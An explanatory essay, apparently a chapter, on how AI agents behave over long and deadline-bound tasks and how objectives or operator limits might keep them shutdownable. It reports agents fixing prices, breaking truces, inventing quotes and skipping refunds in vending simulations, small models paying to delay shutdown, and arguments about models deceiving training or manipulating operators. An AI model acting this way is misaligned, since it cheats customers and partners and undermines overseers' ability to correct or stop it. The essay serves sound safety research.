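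Some of the extreme actions came well before the deadline. Half of the deadline games ended more than two turns early, and one of GPT-5.2's accidental wars came on turn 5 of a possible 15. Payne argues that training on human ratings made GPT-5.2 reluctant to escalate and that the prospect of certain defeat overcame this reluctance, but notes that nobody outside OpenAI can check this. Playing every scenario with and without a deadline in a larger tournament would show how much of the change the deadline causes.

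### From games to work

The clearest practical lesson is that tests should include the kinds of endings an agent will face in use. An operator who watched Gemini 3 Pro for nine rounds would have seen a fairly cooperative partner, and one who watched GPT-5.2 only in open-ended crises would have thought it cautious. A company whose agent will handle a supplier's last order before a contract expires should test it on such an order.

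These rates probably don't carry over to real work. Pechon-Elkins and Chun don't claim that performance in their games extends to unstructured social situations. The warehouse agent would have instructions from its owner and a written contract, and other suppliers might hear that it had cheated one of them. It could also ask to renew the contract, whereas a player can't extend a ten-round game. Defecting in a game breaks no rule, so a model that defects in round 10 might still pay its bills in full during the last week of a real contract. The simulated marketplace in which agents made more double promises was closer to real work, but it combined deadlines with sales targets.

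Cooperation between agents isn't always good for other people. If the agents of two rival paper sellers both keep their prices high, they are cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma sense, but their customers pay more. Affonso cites earlier research in which simple price-setting programs learned to collude in this way on their own. A known last round would give each seller's agent a reason to undercut the other, so a known end date could protect customers, even though it can also give an agent a reason to cheat its supplier.

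## Simulated businesses and societies that run for months

A repeated prisoner's dilemma leaves out most of the warehouse agent's work, such as ordering stock, negotiating with suppliers and answering email. Researchers now have language models run a simulated business for months, or share a renewable resource with other agents. In these simulations, an agent can accumulate cash, fix prices with a competitor or use up a shared resource. It can also lose track of what it is doing, which is sometimes hard for an observer to distinguish from those other behaviors.

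### A year with a vending machine

In Vending-Bench 2, built by the San Francisco startup Andon Labs, a model receives $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year. It sets prices, pays daily fees, handles refund demands and finds suppliers, some of whom try to cheat it. The only headline score is the money balance at the end of the year, averaged over five runs, according to the research group Epoch AI. The test takes about 2,000 turns, compared with 175 or fewer for the other agent benchmarks listed, according to a slide from a talk by Andon Labs' Lukas Petersson, published by AI Engineer (2026).

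In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 finished the simulated year with an average of just over $8,000, according to Futurism. By July, Claude Opus 5 ranked first with $11,182, TechFeed reported. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000, so Opus 5 made less than a fifth of that.

The agent's assigned goal in this simulation is a large bank balance, and its prompt includes the instruction to do "whatever it takes" to get one, so saving money is no evidence that a model hoards resources for their own sake. Stock still in the machine on the last night doesn't count toward the score, so a good agent should stop ordering in time to sell what it has, like the warehouse agent with a 30-day lifespan. It also has less and less reason to keep suppliers and customers happy as the end approaches.

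There is little published evidence on whether agents sell off their stock before a run ends. Claude Opus 4.8 kept notes with titles such as "endgame_plan", but the titles alone don't show that it did so.

In another talk that AI Engineer summarised, Petersson points out that a profit goal alone can make misconduct attractive, as in the earlier tests with targets for returns. For example, a refund immediately lowers the balance, and TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 paid customers only $8.54 in refunds across six runs of the competitive version of the test.

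### Price-fixing between competitors

The competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, puts several agents at the same location with the same customers. They can see each other's prices, send emails and trade, but each has its own score. In the July 2026 round, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol finished with about $7,400, Opus 5 with $7,000 and the Chinese model Kimi K3 with $3,200.

Sol proposed that all three agents sell drinks for no less than $2.15. When the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14, according to a TechCrunch account quoted by Reece (2026). The agents paid $1.50 a bottle, so if they split sales of 90 bottles a day equally at the agreed price, each would make 30 × $0.65 = $19.50 a day. If Sol's lower price drew every customer to its machine, it would make 90 × $0.64 = $57.60 a day until the others responded.

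Opus 5 was the least reliable partner. It broke 11 truces across all runs, compared with two for Sol and one for Kimi. It also invented quotes from rival suppliers when bargaining. At one point it identified price fixing as a possible violation of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, but later moved towards similar deals.

Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes something closer to power-seeking. Claude Fable 5 planned to make a competitor depend on it for wholesale stock so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. This would increase the agent's control over later events, but the purpose of that control was profit. The same model formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of Andon Labs' other business simulations, against 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. If the two models were equally prone to forming cartels, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about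 10% of the time. Fable was also the only model to start a cartel in five Arena runs, but it finished behind both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8.

These models often know that they are in a simulation. Fable reasoned that it could skip a refund because the customers weren't real. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that when Opus 4.8 turned down a shady deal, it seemed to do so more from fear of punishment than on ethical grounds. The prompts may also have put pressure on the models. *Andon Labs*, a set of notes on an Anthropic safety report, quotes an Arena prompt that threatened less profitable agents with shutdown. A model that colludes under those conditions might behave better with real customers, or with an owner who had told it to obey the law.

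### How often agents mislead each other

Anecdotes from a few runs can't show how common such behaviour is. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) covers all 2,583 emails that agents sent each other in 20 Arena runs with 13 models. A language model sorted the emails without being shown who had written them, and a program checked factual claims against the simulator's records. The researchers counted an email as misaligned if it contained a threat, manipulation, an attempt to fix prices or a false factual claim.

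By this measure, 12.6% of the emails were misaligned. They appeared in every run and in about three-quarters of the individual agents' records. False factual claims were the largest group, far more common than collusion. A model's rank by profit didn't predict how often it sent misaligned emails, and the stronger models didn't single out weaker ones.

Li and colleagues tested five conditions that might make a misaligned email more likely, including one based on the sender's revenue. They emphasise two of these. Low stock was associated with 1.58 times the odds of a misaligned email, and having received one from the other agent with 1.65 times the odds. If an email normally had a 12% chance of being misaligned, the chance would be about 18% when the sender was low on stock. An agent with an empty machine needs something from the recipient straight away, which may matter more than how well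 its business does over the year. But this is only a correlation, and a disorganised agent might both run out of stock and send inaccurate emails.

A false claim is also not always a lie. If an agent writes that it has 40 bottles when it has none, it may be deceiving a buyer, or it may have forgotten that it sold them. Li and colleagues therefore had another model read the sender's reasoning for signs of intent to deceive. Quoting the 12.6% as a rate of deception ignores this distinction.

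### Sharing a resource

Over-extraction is easier to measure than deception because a simulator can define how much a group can take without destroying the resource. In GovSim (Piatti et al., 2024), a group of agents shares a resource, such as a fishing lake, for up to 12 months. The fish left in the lake double each month, up to a limit. Even the best model kept the resource from collapsing in fewer than 54% of runs. Piatti and colleagues attributed most failures to the models' inability to work out how their actions would affect the group in the long term. The agents did better when prompted to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did.

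*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) builds on GovSim with a game in which agents may have unequal power. Four copies of a model share a pool of $120 for 12 rounds. After each round, the money left in the pool doubles, up to $120, but the pool collapses if less than $12 remains. In one version, all four are equal. In another, a "boss" sees what the others take before choosing, but can't take more than $30. A "king" also moves last, but can take everything left.

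| Model | Equal agents | With a boss | With a king |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 40% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 40% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 40% | 0% | 0% |

(Share of five runs in which the pool lasted all 12 rounds.)

Borah concludes that unequal power causes the collapse. GPT-5's results support this, because it managed the pool perfectly among equals and with a boss but never with a king. Still, power only makes it possible for the king to empty the pool, and the payoffs give it little reason to do so early. In each round, an agent earns a third of a point for every dollar it takes and a quarter of a point for every dollar left in the pool. Suppose the other three agents take $15 each, leaving $75. A king that takes it all gets 75/3 = 25 points and destroys the pool. A king that takes $15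 gets 5 + 60/4 = 20 points, and the pool refills. Taking everything gains 5 points but gives up at least 20 in the next round, so even a selfish king should hold back if its discount factor γ is above 0.2.

The kings played by GPT-4o-mini took 96% of what the others had left, on average. The four agents together earned only about 42 points per run, compared with 1,032 when they were equals. That looks like a failure to reason about later rounds, or extreme impatience, rather than a clever use of power. The king wasn't always the main reason the pool ran out. In Llama's runs the pool lasted only two rounds although the king took 40% of what the others had left, so the others must have been taking a lot as well.

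The king's best move in the last round is to take everything, whatever the discount factor. In runs that reached that round, the kings played by GPT-4o and o3 took little in the early rounds and a large share only in the last. This is one of the few cases in these longer simulations where a known end visibly changes how much an agent takes. Some models show the same last-round effect in the prisoner's dilemma.

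### Losing the thread

Agents in business simulations also do worse when they lose track of their own plans. In *OutfitterBench* (Huang, Hong and colleagues, 2026), an agent rents out camping equipment for 200 days and receives roughly 1,100 booking requests. Each day starts a new session, so the agent has to rely on business records and its own notes. A returned tent needs cleaning, so it can't go out again until the next day at the earliest. An agent that has promised a tent for Saturday unknowingly breaks that promise if it rents the tent to a walk-in customer who will return it on Saturday morning.

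Huang and colleagues tested seven models once in each of two versions of the simulated world. Several models did worse than a simple set of fixed rules, and only the best model beat the rules in both worlds. Some agents repeatedly booked equipment without leaving time for cleaning, even though they knew it was needed. Others kept their promises but accepted low rents, or judged an investment to be poor but didn't act on that judgement. A few protected future bookings so carefully that they turned away rentals that would have fitted in between.

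The scoring avoids some of Vending-Bench's odd incentives. An agent's final value is its cash plus the resale value of its equipment, minus what it still owes, and the simulator allows 14 more days for outstanding rentals and debts to settle. A new $200 tent starts with a resale value of $110, so buying one near the end lowers the agent's score by $90 instead of $200. Taking payment for a trip after day 200 doesn't help if the agent can't supply the tent. The rules also cap the money tied up in equipment, so this simulation can't show how large a stockpile an agent would build.

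*YC-Bench* has agents run a startup for a simulated year. They choose contracts, manage employees and try to avoid dishonest clients. Of 12 models, only three consistently finished with more than the $200,000 they started with. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, finishing with an average of $1.27 million. The strongest predictor of success was how much an agent used its scratchpad, the only place information survived after the software cut older text from its context. Failure to spot dishonest clients accounted for 47% of bankruptcies, and some agents took on too many projects at once.

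Notes don't help if the agent can't keep them in order. Opus 4.8 rewrote the same strategy document about 100 times per Vending-Bench run and built up a dozen overlapping notes. It often left its vending machine mostly empty and sent roughly thirty times as much money to fraudulent suppliers as Opus 4.7. It did much better when Andon Labs lowered its reasoning effort from "Max" to "High". At "Max" it used about five times as many reasoning tokens, so its software compressed the transcript more than twice as often, and Andon Labs suspects that the agent forgot more as a result. Fable 5 performed similarly at different effort levels, so the effect may be specific to Opus 4.8.

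Similar trouble occurred outside simulation. Fortune (2026) reports that Vendo, an Andon Labs agent handling dozens of simultaneous requests for a conference, recorded items as bought when they weren't. It then rushed to order everything the night before, and the goods arrived just in time.

### Strategy or noise

An agent with $8,000 in the bank and an empty vending machine could be saving for a large purchase, or it could have forgotten to restock. It is often impossible to tell which from a single run. Repeating the run should help, because a strategy should show up again, while confused behavior should vary between runs.

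*The Hot Mess of AI*, by Hägele and colleagues (2026), measures this by giving a model the same task many times and splitting its average error into *bias*, which is the same every time, and *variance*, which changes from run to run. Incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. For example, if an agent should order 100 boxes but orders 150 every time, its mean squared error is 2,500 and its incoherence is 0. If it orders 50 half the time and 150 the other half, the error is the same, but its incoherence is 1.

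Hägele and colleagues found that the longer models spent reasoning and acting, the more incoherent their failures became. They predict that when capable AI systems fail on long tasks, the failures will tend to resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Larger models were more incoherent in some settings and less in others.

RobertM (2026) replied on the forum LessWrong that larger models were more coherent in most of the experiments, and that the paper's technical meaning of "incoherence" is far from the everyday one. The second point matters a good deal for safety, because an agent can reduce both its bias and its variance and still score as more incoherent. For example, if an agent's orders have a bias of 30 boxes and a variance of 400, the error is 900 + 400 = 1,300, and incoherence, which is variance's share of that error, is 31%. If training cuts the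 bias to 10 and the variance to 300, the error falls to 400 but incoherence rises to 75%.

The link between longer reasoning and incoherence is also hard to interpret, because models tend to think longer about problems they find difficult. Giving models a larger reasoning budget slightly improved coherence. Variable behaviour can also serve a fixed goal. Fable 5 formed cartels in nine of twelve runs, which counts as variance, but it was presumably trying to increase its bank balance in all twelve.

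### The missing comparison

Nearly every one of these simulations has a single fixed length. A Vending-Bench run lasts a year, an OutfitterBench season 200 days plus settlement, and Borah's game 12 rounds. They show how agents behave over long runs, but not whether the length makes them hoard, collude or lose track. Comparing the simulations doesn't help much, since they also differ in their rules, models and scoring.

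Andon Labs could start identical copies of a vending business and tell the agents that the final balance counts after 60, 120 or 365 days. Over the first 50 days, the agents' transcripts would be about the same length and only the stated end date would differ, so their behavior could be compared. If agents with a distant end date stocked up more or tried harder to control a rival's supplies, that would be evidence that the objective horizon matters. Agents that look ahead to the end should also break more truces in the last few weeks than earlier in the run, and this increase should come sooner in the shorter runs.

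To study confusion, the researchers would keep the end date fixed and vary how often the software compresses the transcript. They could also tell some agents that money above $5,000 earns no further credit. If an agent still squeezed its competitors after reaching $5,000, the scoring would be a much weaker explanation for its behavior.

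## Objectives that ignore the far future

The vending-machine agents had to maximise a year-end bank balance, so fixing prices or controlling a rival's supplies could increase it months later. A developer could try to give an agent an objective that makes such plans worthless. Researchers have designed agents that value only the present step, an agent that stops earning reward before it can affect the outside world, and agents that have no preference about how long they run. Some of these designs come with proofs, but the proofs help only if the agent has the intended objective.

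### Agents that value only the present step

The online essay *Open Problems with Myopia* calls agents with a discount factor of γ = 0 "time-limited myopic". Its standard example is an agent that imitates a person. Each action only has to match what the person would do at that moment, so the agent never imitates badly now to make later imitation easier.

The main hope is that myopia prevents deception. A deceptive model gives up something it wants now by behaving well during training, so that it can pursue its own goal later. An agent that places no value on the future has no reason to make this sacrifice.

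The essay examines this hope by imagining a button that gives the agent 1 point in the current episode but takes away 10 in the next. A myopic agent should always press it. An agent that doesn't press it is giving up present reward for future reward, as a deceptive agent would.

Even an agent with γ = 0 might hold back, though. Suppose it assumes that the agents in earlier episodes reason exactly as it does. If they all press, each agent after the first scores 1 − 10 = −9 points, and if none press, each scores 0. The agent may treat its own restraint as evidence that its predecessor also held back, and so refrain to raise its score in this episode. The essay calls this reasoning *superrationality*.

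Uncertainty about the date can have a similar effect. Suppose pressing instead takes 10 points from every agent after step 1,000. An agent that thinks there is a probability p that it is already past that point expects 1 − 10p points from pressing, so it refrains if p is above 10%. A model that can't tell whether it is in training or in use might behave deceptively for the same reason.

Ordinary training should discourage superrational restraint, because pressing adds a point regardless of what earlier agents did. Another online essay, *Non-myopia stories* (2023), points out that this pressure disappears once training ends. *Open Problems with Myopia* suggests giving agents a deliberately "dumb" decision theory so that they never reason in these ways. One commenter thought this would probably be about as hard as giving the agents good goals.

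A myopic agent can also have a bad goal. For any sequence of actions, there is some immediate reward that would justify it, much as Turner and colleagues' formula reproduces a patient agent's behaviour at a lower discount factor. An agent that really had γ = 0 would be little use in the warehouse without something like MONA's approval reward.

### Steep discounting

A developer could also choose a discount factor that is low but above 0, so that the agent has some foresight but little incentive to stay switched on. In *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024) give steep discounting as an example of something that can encourage shutdown even if the objective doesn't accurately reflect human values. They then ask whether an agent that shuts down in testing will still do so in slightly different surroundings.

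Suppose that every policy scoring within ε of the best possible score shuts down in fewer than N steps on average. Gunter and colleagues prove that in a sufficiently similar environment, every policy within ε/2 of the best shuts down in fewer than N + 1 steps, provided it doesn't "play dead". Playing dead means entering a state that closely resembles being off but that the agent can leave. If a small change to the environment creates such a state, the agent may never shut down.

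To apply the theorem, a developer has to know the reward function the agent is maximising. Gunter and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't cover an agent that has learned a different goal from the one its developers trained it on.

### An agent in a sealed room

In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter let their agent plan over a whole episode but physically prevent it from affecting the outside world until the episode is over. The agent runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. At each step it prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. Opening the door ends the episode. In a follow-up paper, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), the door opens only after the agent has received a reward of 0 for every remaining step.

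The agent maximises its total reward for the current episode. Anything it causes outside the room happens after the last of those rewards, so money, allies and copies of itself on other computers are no use to it. The episode doesn't have to be especially short, as long as the rewards come before the outside effects.

However, the agent has to learn where its rewards come from, and a wrong explanation could bring the incentive back. Suppose the computer stores each reward in its memory. The agent could conclude that its reward is the number the operator types or that it is the number that ends up in memory, since both explanations fit everything it has seen equally well. If it believes the second, it has a reason to influence people outside, who might later change the stored number.

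The proof therefore relies on Cohen's Space Requirements Assumption, which is roughly that an explanation involving the outside world takes more memory to compute than one covering only the room. This matters because the agent favours explanations that need less memory. The guarantee is also asymptotic, so it holds only after enough episodes. In a forum post, *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, Cohen suspects that the agent would be unambitious for its whole life, but has proved only the long-run result.

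Cohen and colleagues also prove that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor, who takes over for an episode when the agent has a lot to learn. Because the mentor does the exploring, the agent doesn't have to try dangerous actions to find out whether they bring reward. But the agent would have to simulate the entire world and many alternatives to it, so nobody could run the algorithm as written. Its designers hope practical systems can use its safety features.

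Commenters on the forum post pointed out that the agent would give answers that look good to the operator, which aren't always good. It might also manipulate the operator into giving it the maximum reward. One commenter imagined an operator with worrying symptoms who asks whether they need emergency treatment. If the honest answer is yes, hearing it will make the operator leave. With 50 steps left and a typical reward of 0.8 per step, the agent would lose 40 points by answering honestly, so it says no. Cohen replied that the agent is suitable only for tasks that the operator can judge without leaving the room.

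This restriction rules out most of the work companies now give to agents. The warehouse agent couldn't do its job from inside the box, because ordering paper or emailing a customer affects the outside world while the agent is still earning rewards.

### Agents that don't care how long they run

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, removes the agent's interest in how long it runs without changing its horizon. POST stands for "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories", where a trajectory is everything that happens to the agent up to its shutdown. A POST-agent can prefer one ten-day run to another, but it has no preference between a ten-day run and a twenty-day run, however good or bad either is.

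Here, an agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X over Y, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random. Making a ten-day run and a twenty-day run equally valuable wouldn't be enough, because an extra dollar in the longer run would make the agent prefer it and give the agent a reason to resist shutdown. A POST-agent would still choose at random despite the extra dollar. People can have similar gaps in their preferences. Someone may have no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, and still have none when the shop adds chocolate chips to the mint, even though they like mint better with the chips.

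In Thornley's main example, an agent that cares only about making paperclips learns that people want to switch it off. It can allow this or spend one paperclip's worth of effort resisting.

| | Shut down after step 1 | Shut down after step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 paperclip (90% chance) | 3 paperclips (10% chance) |
| Resist | 0 paperclips (10% chance) | 2 paperclips (90% chance) |

An ordinary agent compares the expected totals. Allowing shutdown gives 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2 paperclips and resisting gives 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, so it resists. A POST-agent has no preference between running for one step and running for two, so it gains nothing by making the longer run more likely. Allowing shutdown gives it more paperclips whether it runs for one step (1 against 0) or two (3 against 2), so it allows shutdown, even though its goal is useless to people.

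Thornley calls this behaviour *Neutrality*: the agent never gives anything up to shift probability between different run lengths. To derive it, he assumes that a competent agent won't give anything up to influence a choice between outcomes it has no preference between. For example, someone who is happy with any flavour won't bribe the ice-cream seller to serve a particular one. He also argues that real agents will always give every run length some probability under every option. An agent that was certain how long it would run under each option would instead choose at random between allowing and resisting shutdown.

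A neutral agent can still be farsighted. Thornley adds conditions under which it acts as if it can't change its chances of surviving to each date. Suppose such an agent can earn its user either $1 now or $3 later, and might be shut down in between. If it gives equal weight to being shut down and to surviving, taking the money now scores 1 + 1 = 2 and investing scores 0 + 3 = 3, so it invests. Neutrality therefore doesn't stop an agent from saving, hoarding or taking resources for purposes other than avoiding shutdown.

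### Where neutrality fails

Ignoring the risk of shutdown can make an agent reckless. In another of Thornley's examples, an agent can earn $1 through legal work or steal $2, and will earn a further $100 if it is still running at the next step. It has a 99% chance of still running if it works and a 1% chance if it steals. Working earns $100 on average and stealing earns $3. But stealing earns $1 more than working whether or not the agent is shut down before the next step, so a neutral agent steals. Thornley replies that people can at least shut this agent down and retrain it to dislike stealing.

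An agent can also have reason to resist if it would learn something by surviving. Suppose the paperclip agent would learn from surviving an attempt to resist that it is powerful enough to make 10 paperclips at the second step. Resisting is now worse if the run is short (0 paperclips instead of 1) but better if it is long (10 instead of 3). The proof of Neutrality no longer applies, and an agent that weighted the two lengths equally would resist. Thornley thinks the attempt would be feeble, because surviving after almost no effort would be even stronger evidence of power. In his version of the example, the agent's preferred attempt raises its chance of surviving from 10% to only 10.01%.

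An agent might also arrange in advance to resist shutdown. Suppose it will soon learn whether a deal is worth $3 or nothing, and can first build a robot that will prevent its shutdown only if the deal is worth $3. More of its long runs would then include the $3, which raises the average outcome of a long run from $2.50 to $3.33 and leaves the average for a short run unchanged. A neutral agent builds the robot if it costs little enough. Once the agent learns the deal's value, it has no reason to resist shutdown itself, so the danger comes from machines or commitments it sets up beforehand. Thornley expects these to be costly and easy for people to notice.

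### Training agents to be neutral

Thornley and colleagues first trained very simple agents this way in small grids. *Towards shutdownable agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to neural networks and language models. In one grid, an agent is shut down after two steps, which gives it time to collect a coin worth 2. It can also press a button that delays shutdown by one step, which gives it time to reach a coin worth 4.

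The agent plays the same grid many times without being able to remember its earlier choices. The reward for a coin of value c is

λ^(n − E/k) × c/m

where n is how often the agent has already chosen this run length, E is the number of rounds so far, k is the number of possible lengths, m is the most it could collect in a run of this length, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1. Suppose λ is 0.9 and the agent has chosen the long run in all of the first ten rounds. The rewards for another long run are multiplied by 0.9⁵ = 0.59, and those for a short run by 0.9⁻⁵ = 1.69. An agent that can't remember its past choices does best by choosing each length half the time and then collecting as much as it can.

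On new grids, the neural networks scored 0.75 and 0.77 for neutrality, depending on the training algorithm. An even split between lengths scores 1, and a 78–22 split scores about 0.76. The networks also collected a larger share of the coins available for their chosen length than ordinary agents did. The ordinary agents did better on the training grids, so Cullen and colleagues suspect that random choices helped prevent overfitting.

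The team then trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on 2,048 written choices between short and long runs. In the harder test, the models faced a kind of choice that wasn't in the training. They could make a longer run more likely, which raised their expected score but lowered their score at each possible length, as resisting does in the paperclip example.

| | Qwen, before | Qwen, after | Llama, before | Llama, after |
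|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of choosing the longer run | 99.5% | 48.7% | 78.9% | 50.2% |
| Probability of paying to delay shutdown | 62% | 30% | 42% | 23% |
| Prompts on which paying was the most likely answer | 59% | 1% | 53% | 0% |

The training clearly carried over to the new choices, but a fully neutral agent would never pay. A model with a 30% chance of paying at each of ten separate opportunities would pay at least once with 97% probability. The same model would almost never pay if its software always picked the most likely answer.

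The researchers also checked whether the models had merely learned to avoid anything to do with shutdown. Qwen mostly had not. It delayed shutdown when doing so improved its score at every run length, and was close to indifferent when it could delay without giving anything up. Llama was reluctant to delay even when doing so improved its score at every run length. In an earlier version with a smaller Llama model, the model influenced a human overseer to get a longer run 91% of the time before training and 47% after.

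These tests measured only the probabilities that models gave to labelled answers. Biyani and colleagues tested whether agents stop when ordered to in the middle of real tasks. A similar test could show whether trained neutrality persists in an agent with tools. Cullen and colleagues plan to test agents in more realistic settings.

### What neutrality costs

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) argues that neutral agents lose too much performance. He compares them to a tax dodger who reasons that he will be better off not paying, whether or not he goes to jail. The tax dodger ignores that paying makes jail less likely. Similarly, a neutral agent ignores that its choices affect how long it can keep working.

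The measure of usefulness in the grid experiments does not capture this loss, because it compares an agent only with the best possible run of the same length. Suppose a short run can collect 2 coins and a long one 100. An agent that picks each length half the time and collects every coin it can averages 51 coins, yet it gets the same perfect score as an agent that always collects 100. The loss grows without limit as the long run becomes more valuable. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense.

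Thornley expects deployed agents to be uncertain about how long they will run, and therefore not to pick lengths at random. That would avoid the coin-toss loss but not the loss in the stealing example, where the agent gives up about $97 on average to gain $1. Thornley argues that this isn't a mistake by the agent's own standards, because the agent doesn't prefer the longer run. However, the user probably prefers the longer run.

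Thorstad also doubts that developers need to accept this drawback. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat what it finds on a walk but drops it when told to. An agent could similarly prefer to keep running but prefer to stop once someone asks, because it cares what people want and because the request suggests that something is wrong. This works only if the agent cares about people or about the harm they are warning of, and Thornley designed neutrality as a backup for agents that care about neither. Whether the drawback is worth accepting therefore depends on how likely developers are to produce such an agent by accident.

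### How short training could produce long-term goals

Rewarding an agent over short episodes doesn't guarantee that it will care only about the current episode. *Non-myopia stories* lists reasons for this, using the example of an agent rewarded each evening for the stamps it collected that day.

Training may favour simple goals that fit the rewards, and long-term goals may be simpler than short-term ones. For example, "collect stamps" is shorter than "collect stamps until 11:59 tonight". A language model might also adopt long-term goals from the people it has learned to imitate. If a user asks it to run a company as a famous entrepreneur would, it may plan years ahead as the entrepreneur does.

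The reward may also depend on someone's forecast. Suppose a programmer rewards each change to an app according to how many users they expect it to attract. A model could score well by forecasting user numbers itself and choosing the changes with the highest forecasts. It would then be optimising for growth long after the episode ends, even though it received every reward during the episode. The essay credits this point to the AI researcher Richard Ngo. Selection between agents can also lead to optimisation beyond the episode, as Krueger and colleagues showed with their outer training loop.

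Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, described the most worrying route. Suppose the agent could collect 10 stamps a day of all colours, but has learned to want only blue ones, of which it can collect 6. If it cares only about today, it collects the blue stamps and gets a reward of 6. Now suppose a small change during training makes it care about blue stamps in the future too. It may realise that further training will change its goal unless it collects every colour. It does so, planning to return to blue stamps after training, and its reward rises to 10. Training therefore reinforces the change that made it care about the future.

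Training could instead correct the goal to "collect all stamps", which would also earn a reward of 10. Hubinger's argument holds only if extending the network's goal into the future is an easier change than correcting it. That seems doubtful for stamps, but more plausible for a complicated goal such as helping a user in every way they would want.

In a 2023 report on scheming, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes two ways a model could acquire long-term goals. It could develop them before it starts playing along with training, perhaps through simplicity or imitation. Training could also create them because they make the model play along, which is the case Hubinger's argument addresses. Developers may be able to catch the first kind early by offering a model chances to give up reward now for a benefit after the episode, and training it to decline. Once a model understands its training,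 however, it might decline only because it expects a test.

### Why such goals may be rare

Training never directly rewards a model for caring about what happens after the episode. If a long-term goal leads the model to give up reward during the episode, training works against that goal. The goal can survive if it doesn't affect the model's behaviour in training, but then training doesn't reinforce it. Hubinger's route avoids this problem only for a model that already has a wrong goal, understands how training works and can plan around it.

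The simplicity argument is also weaker than it looks. A model may learn to collect whatever stamps are in front of it without representing any date, in which case it has no deadline but also no plan for next year. In the comments on *Non-myopia stories*, one reader argued that training would produce habits that had led to stamps in the past, not necessarily an agent that plans to get as many as possible. Another replied that planners would beat agents that rely on habit, since a planner can respond to a change before losing any reward. If the second reader is right, the risk should grow as developers train agents on work that requires more planning.

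There is little direct evidence for or against the idea that training can produce long-term goals. Krueger and colleagues' Q-learning agents sometimes acted to benefit later episodes without an outer loop, although one commenter thought nobody had shown this. The agents did so mostly by repeating their previous actions, which doesn't show that training can produce a long-term goal. Imitation seems the most plausible way for a language model to acquire one, but a model can write a long-term plan for someone else without caring whether it succeeds.

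### How short is short enough

Suppose training does give an agent the intended short horizon. A forum post, *Can time preferences make AI safe?*, proposes an objective whose value drops to zero on a fixed date. If a deceptive plan would benefit the agent only after that date, the agent has no reason to pursue it, and might even reveal the plan if that brought it a reward sooner. The agent would also need a clock it couldn't tamper with.

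A short horizon gives less protection as agents become more capable, because a more capable agent can complete the same plan faster. Suppose a harmful plan takes 1,000 hours, and the agent's speed then doubles repeatedly. After six doublings the plan takes about 16 hours, so a one-day horizon no longer rules it out. After ten doublings it takes just under an hour, so a one-hour horizon no longer rules it out either. By this argument, no horizon above zero stays short enough if agents keep improving.

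Extreme myopia differs in kind from heavy discounting, because an agent with a discount factor of γ = 0 gives later rewards no weight. At γ = 0.5 per step, a reward ten steps away has a weight of about 1/1,000, so the agent would give up 1 point now to gain more than 1,024 points then. At γ = 0, no later reward is large enough to justify that sacrifice, and speeding up the later steps doesn't help. A developer could also limit the influence of later rewards by capping the reward at 1 point per step. At γ = 0.5, everything from the tenth step onward would then be worth at most 0.002 points today.

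But, as with MONA, the protection depends on how much the agent can do in one step. A single action might launch a program that runs for months. An agent with γ = 0 gives no weight to what the program does next month, but it will still launch the program if that earns the highest immediate reward.

Developers can't keep shortening the horizon, because much useful work involves delays that a faster agent can't remove. A delivery of paper to a warehouse may take a week however quickly the agent works, so an agent with a one-day horizon has no reason to order any. But breaking into a computer system takes less time as agents get faster, so the longest safe horizon shrinks while the warehouse still needs a horizon of about a week. Once the safe horizon is shorter than a week, the warehouse's owner has to do the ordering, or find someone who can judge today whether an order will be useful when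 it arrives.

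## Limits on how long an agent may run

An operator can limit how long an agent runs without knowing its objective. The warehouse's owner might shut the agent down every evening, give it a supplier password that expires on Friday, or approve each order before it goes out. A person or program outside the agent enforces these limits, so they also restrict an agent that gives full weight to profits ten years away. But the limits don't change what the agent values, so it would still have a reason to arrange for its work to continue after it stops.

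### Caps on a single run

Operators often set several caps at once. *Bounded Autonomy* (2026), which tests a defence against attacks that make agents waste computing resources, allows 35 minutes per task. Within that time, an agent is limited to 100 steps, 100 language model calls, 400 tool calls and a token budget. Each tool call can last up to two minutes. If every call took that long, the agent would run out of time after 17 calls, but an agent with fast tools would probably reach another cap first.

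Such caps limit how much an agent can do before anyone looks at its work. If the warehouse agent can take 100 steps, place one order per step and spend up to $200 on each order, it can spend at most $20,000 in a run. A cap on steps gives much less protection against a single harmful action, such as deleting the customer records, which an agent with permission can do in one step.

### Permissions that expire

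An agent that works for months can collect a lot of access. It might get a supplier's password in March and access to the payroll system in June to correct one invoice, and still have both in December. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes giving every permission an expiry time. An agent can pass a permission on to a helper agent, but the helper's copy can't last longer than the original. For long jobs, a controlling program renews the permissions at intervals and records each renewal. An attacker who takes over the agent can then use only the permissions that are still valid, and only until they expire.

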